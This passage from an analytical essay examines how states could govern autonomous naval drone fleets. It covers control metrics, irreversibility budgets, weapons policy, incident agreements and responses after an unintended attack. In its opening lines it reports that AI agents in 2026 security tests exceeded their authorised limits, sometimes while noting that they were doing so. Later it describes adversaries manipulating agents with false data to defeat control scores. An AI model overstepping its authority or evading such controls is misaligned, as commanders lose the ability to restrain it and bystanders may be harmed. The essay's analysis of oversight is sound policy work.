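Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is not very encouraging. Much evidence shows that advance care directives fail to produce the results that matter to patients, partly because conditions near death change quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. She replies that machines, unlike patients, cannot change their minds or depart from what a commander has authorised. Machines may be unable to change their minds, but agents in the 2026 security tests did depart from their authority, sometimes after noting that they were doing so. A directive therefore needs limits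 that the agent cannot override.

One way to enforce those limits is to make the authority machine-readable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI agent, tying it to a legally responsible person who could withdraw its authority, and checking its acts against a digital legal instrument as they happen. This would be useful for an expiry date or a boundary on a chart, but "hostile intent" stays vague in any format. The paper lists empirical validation as an open question.

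### Measuring understanding and damage

A's navy would also want to know whether the fleet had understood the order. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a set of measures for this. For the first, officers write down what each of *N* test instructions is supposed to mean. Testers give the instructions to the agent, sometimes along with false intelligence, and score the distance *d* between the intended meaning and the agent's interpretation, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The *interpretive alignment score* (IAS) is one minus the average distance:

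IAS = 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *N*

The agency buying the system sets the pass mark, and an alert sounds if the score falls below 0.7 in operation.

Averaging across instructions is a poor way to score a fleet's understanding when one serious misreading can start a crisis. A fleet that understands 19 of 20 instructions perfectly but gets the one about hostile intent completely wrong scores 1 − 1/20, or 0.95, the same as the healthy drones at the start of Sahoo's example. It could get six of the 20 completely wrong and score 0.7 without setting off the alert. For disagreements about facts, Sahoo uses the largest gap between the operator's confidence and the agent's. A navy should likewise look at the worst result for any instruction about force.

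His *irreversibility budget* limits how much an agent can do that no one can undo. Engineers give each action a score *r* from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent keeps a running total:

spent = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ

When the total reaches the commander's limit, the agent has to stop and ask. This helps with the problem Oktenli describes, where small steps each look permissible but together do harm.

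Suppose the fleet has a budget of 1. Following the survey ship scores 0, each attempt to block it scores 0.1 and disabling it scores 1. After six hours and three attempts to block the ship, the fleet has used 0.3. It is still within its budget, so it may fire on the ship and disable it, which brings the total to 1.3. It has to ask only after that. The rule would work better if the fleet checked the total before acting. It would then have to ask before firing, because 0.3 + 1 is more than 1. Sahoo also wants agents to show their planned actions and how much of the budget they expect to use, which would help if an officer was watching.

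Sahoo's *control quality score* is the lowest of six measures, including the interpretive alignment score, how fully the agent obeys corrections, and the share of the irreversibility budget that remains. Below 0.6 the agent may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 it must switch to a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base. In the strait, the share of the budget left before the shot is 0.7, so the score would lead to closer monitoring but would not stop the fleet from firing.

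The scheme's best feature may be that software outside the agent enforces these restrictions, so the agent cannot reason its way around them.

In Sahoo's worked example, an enemy feeds false sensor data to eight surveillance drones, and their score falls from 0.92 to 0.58. An officer then resets the beliefs of one drone that had mostly ignored a correction, and the score recovers to 0.86. But shortly before the recovery, the irreversibility budget had capped the score at 0.71. An agent can't recover budget it has spent, so the score could rise above 0.71 only if the commander added to the budget, which the example doesn't mention. A trial would probably have exposed this inconsistency.

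None of the three proposals has been put into practice. Deveraux applies his pillars to invented missions, Devitt offers a method but no worked example of a directive, and Sahoo says that the measures need to be calibrated on real agents. Militaries already use some of the parts, such as operator training, limited search areas and simulations, but that doesn't show that the combination would work for an agent that interprets goals.

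### What current policy requires

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Deveraux notes that "appropriate" appears nearly two dozen times in this short document, and the text never specifies how much judgement is enough.

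The directive does include something like the bounded order. It requires a system to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions. On Deveraux's reading, a system that can't do this and can't reach an operator has to return to base or destroy itself rather than carry on under some broader intent. That reading would rule out the fleet's original latitude whenever the link was down. It would also let an enemy send the fleet home by jamming the link, which is why the bounded order keeps the fleet with the convoy for a few hours.

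This text may already be out of date. In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security that told agencies to speed up adoption while keeping systems reliable and controllable (Edwards 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). It also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) argued for updating the existing definitions, at a time when people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant.

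Other American documents point towards more delegation. The targeting doctrine revised in April warns that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, which will build and provide autonomous systems for the whole military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

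Britain has said since 2022 that it opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human involvement suited to the context. It is now debating whether to drop the requirement that people choose the targets. If it did, rivals could no longer assume that a British officer chose whatever a British weapon hit, and Britain would need to tell them what they could assume instead.

International rules are further off. The review conference of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva in November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions need consensus, so a single country can block them. Some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree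 at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop".

Government experts have already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Over the next two years they will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to limit the rest, Anews reports.

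Even a strong protocol might not cover what happened in the strait. The convention deals with armed conflict, and A and B were at peace. A ban on weapons that target people also might not prohibit a fleet from shooting at a ship's engine.

### What could B know beforehand?

Older agreements between rival navies are a better precedent. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships regularly harassed each other at sea, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It obliged ships watching the other side to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, banned mock attacks on the other side's ships and required agreed signals during close manoeuvres. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents.

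The agreement didn't fix a minimum distance or limit the size of either fleet, so both sides gave up little by signing it. Many naval officers credit it with reducing dangerous encounters, though relations were also improving when it began. It couldn't prevent deliberate encounters, such as when Soviet warships bumped two American ships that had entered Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union in 1988.

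A 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities went further. It covered troops who strayed across a border, dangerous use of lasers and interference with command networks, and it let the two sides set up areas of special caution. If an incident occurred, they had to stop the activity and settle the matter without force. The rule on command networks would be especially useful for autonomous fleets, because B may want to jam A's vessels, and A could then no longer call them off.

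The analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed a similar agreement on incidents with autonomous systems. For the strait, it could include a signal showing that a vessel was acting without a remote operator, a minimum distance, and a rule that following another ship is not hostile intent. A navy could fake the signal, but if it were caught, others would trust its later signals less. The annual meetings may matter as much as the rules, because B's officers could ask why a vessel had turned towards their ship last March and compare the answer with what the vessel did next.

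A can also declare some of its rules without an agreement, as Turkey did before it shot down the Russian bomber. Turkey's warning didn't prevent the shootdown, but it left little doubt about Turkey's policy. A declaration of what the fleet will *not* do would be more reassuring, and B could test it every time a survey ship passed.

In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. How much it helps in a case like the strait will depend on whether it covers military systems and whether the person who answers can reach the fleet's commander. Sahoo wants international incident reporting modelled on aviation, so that a state is less likely to mistake another's loss of control for deliberate escalation. Routine reports of minor failures could help more than a hotline used only in a crisis. If A had reported three earlier misreadings by its fleet, B would have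 had some reason to believe A's explanation of the fourth.

### After a shot

If the fleet fires on the survey ship anyway, A can take five steps. B learns less from a step if a government that had ordered the attack could easily take it too.

| Step | Cost to A | Could a government that ordered the attack do it cheaply? | What B can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the fleet | Convoys lose protection | No, if it wanted to control the strait | Whether the vessels stop |
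| Notify B | Very little | Yes | Whether later evidence fits the account |
| Narrow the authority | A lasting loss of freedom to act | No, if it wanted survey ships gone | Partly, through inspections and safe passages |
| Pay compensation | Money | Yes, if it is rich | Whether the money arrives |
| Discipline officials | Careers and perhaps morale | Yes, with a scapegoat | Who lost a job, but not always why |

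The *halt* should come first, because further attacks would discredit everything else A said. A also has to know which vessels have received the order. Sahoo scores a group of agents by the share that respond and behave as ordered, so if 18 of 20 vessels do, the score is 0.9. His scheme treats that as normal operation, but two silent, armed vessels are a serious problem during a halt. A should give B their last known positions and tell it what their instructions allow them to do without a link. That would embarrass A and expose the two vessels to attack, but if one of them then fired, B would have less reason to conclude that A had lied.

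*Notification* is easy to send, so it is weak evidence, but B needs it quickly. The first message should state only what A knows: that one of its vessels fired, that it has ordered a halt and that it doesn't yet know why the vessel fired. Early false claims damaged American credibility in 1988. Iran made a similar mistake in January 2020, when it denied for three days that it had shot down a Ukrainian airliner and then had to admit it.

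*Narrower authority* is probably the most convincing step, because A gives up something it would have wanted to keep if it had ordered the attack. But the change is hard to prove. A could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the new rules and software with a neutral state, whose inspectors would check it against the files on vessels in port. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but any change to the files would alter it. A match would show that A hadn't secretly restored the old version, though not how the software behaves, and inspectors would also need to check the memory that each vessel had built up at sea. A could also promise to give notice before widening the rules again, so that doing so secretly would at least break a promise.

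*Compensation* and *discipline* are useful but easier to discount. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, killing three people. The US government said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav supply agency but had used the wrong location. President Clinton apologised, the United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others. The Chinese government still rejected the explanation. B might likewise accept A's money and still believe that A meant to hit its ship.

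Discipline also creates a conflict between learning from mistakes and reassuring B. Deveraux says that a commander or an operator need not lose their job over a mistaken attack, and his model, aviation safety, depends on people reporting mistakes without expecting punishment for each one. B may want someone dismissed. A could protect officers who reported problems honestly and remove those who had ignored a known fault or approved a reckless rule. It could then publish the finding without the technical details. Sahoo similarly suggests keeping the details classified but telling civilian overseers that an incident happened, who was accountable and what changed.

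### Do published limits help an enemy?

An enemy who knows the bounded order can look for ways around it. If the fleet never fires on a ship for following a convoy, B can put mines on a survey ship and follow the convoy until it is time to lay them. If the fleet gives up most of its freedom to act when it loses contact, B can jam its communications. Feaver and Geers raised the same concern about publishing the rules for nuclear pre-delegation.

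Sahoo describes a version aimed at safety measures, which he calls "denial-of-governance". An enemy could feed the fleet odd data until its control score fell and its own software restricted it. He proposes hiding the exact thresholds and varying them at random within approved ranges. This makes the system harder to manipulate, but secrecy about when the fleet fires would bring back the original problem, because a rival can't avoid a threshold it doesn't know.

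A can publish the limits that an innocent captain needs to stay safe, and conceal those that mainly help an attacker. B's captain needs to know how far to stay from a convoy, and that following one is safe but steering at a tanker is not. The captain doesn't need to know how confident the software must be before it classifies an object as a mine, which vessels have working guns, or that a vessel without a link goes home after six hours. B may discover some of this by experiment, so A would have to change the secret settings from time to time.

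If B exploits a published limit, it also makes its intentions clearer. A ship that lays mines under the protection of the survey-ship rule has committed a hostile act, and B can hardly claim afterwards that A misread an innocent voyage. Deliberate jamming is likewise a sign to A's officers that the encounter is probably not routine, and they can send a crewed ship. Some danger remains, since the first mine may sink a tanker before anyone reacts. A would accept a somewhat greater risk from a deliberate attack in return for a smaller risk of starting a conflict by mistake. That trade seems worthwhile in peacetime, when survey ships are common and disguised minelayers are rare. If war became likely, A could withdraw the published limits, but it should tell B when they end, or B's captains will go on relying on them.
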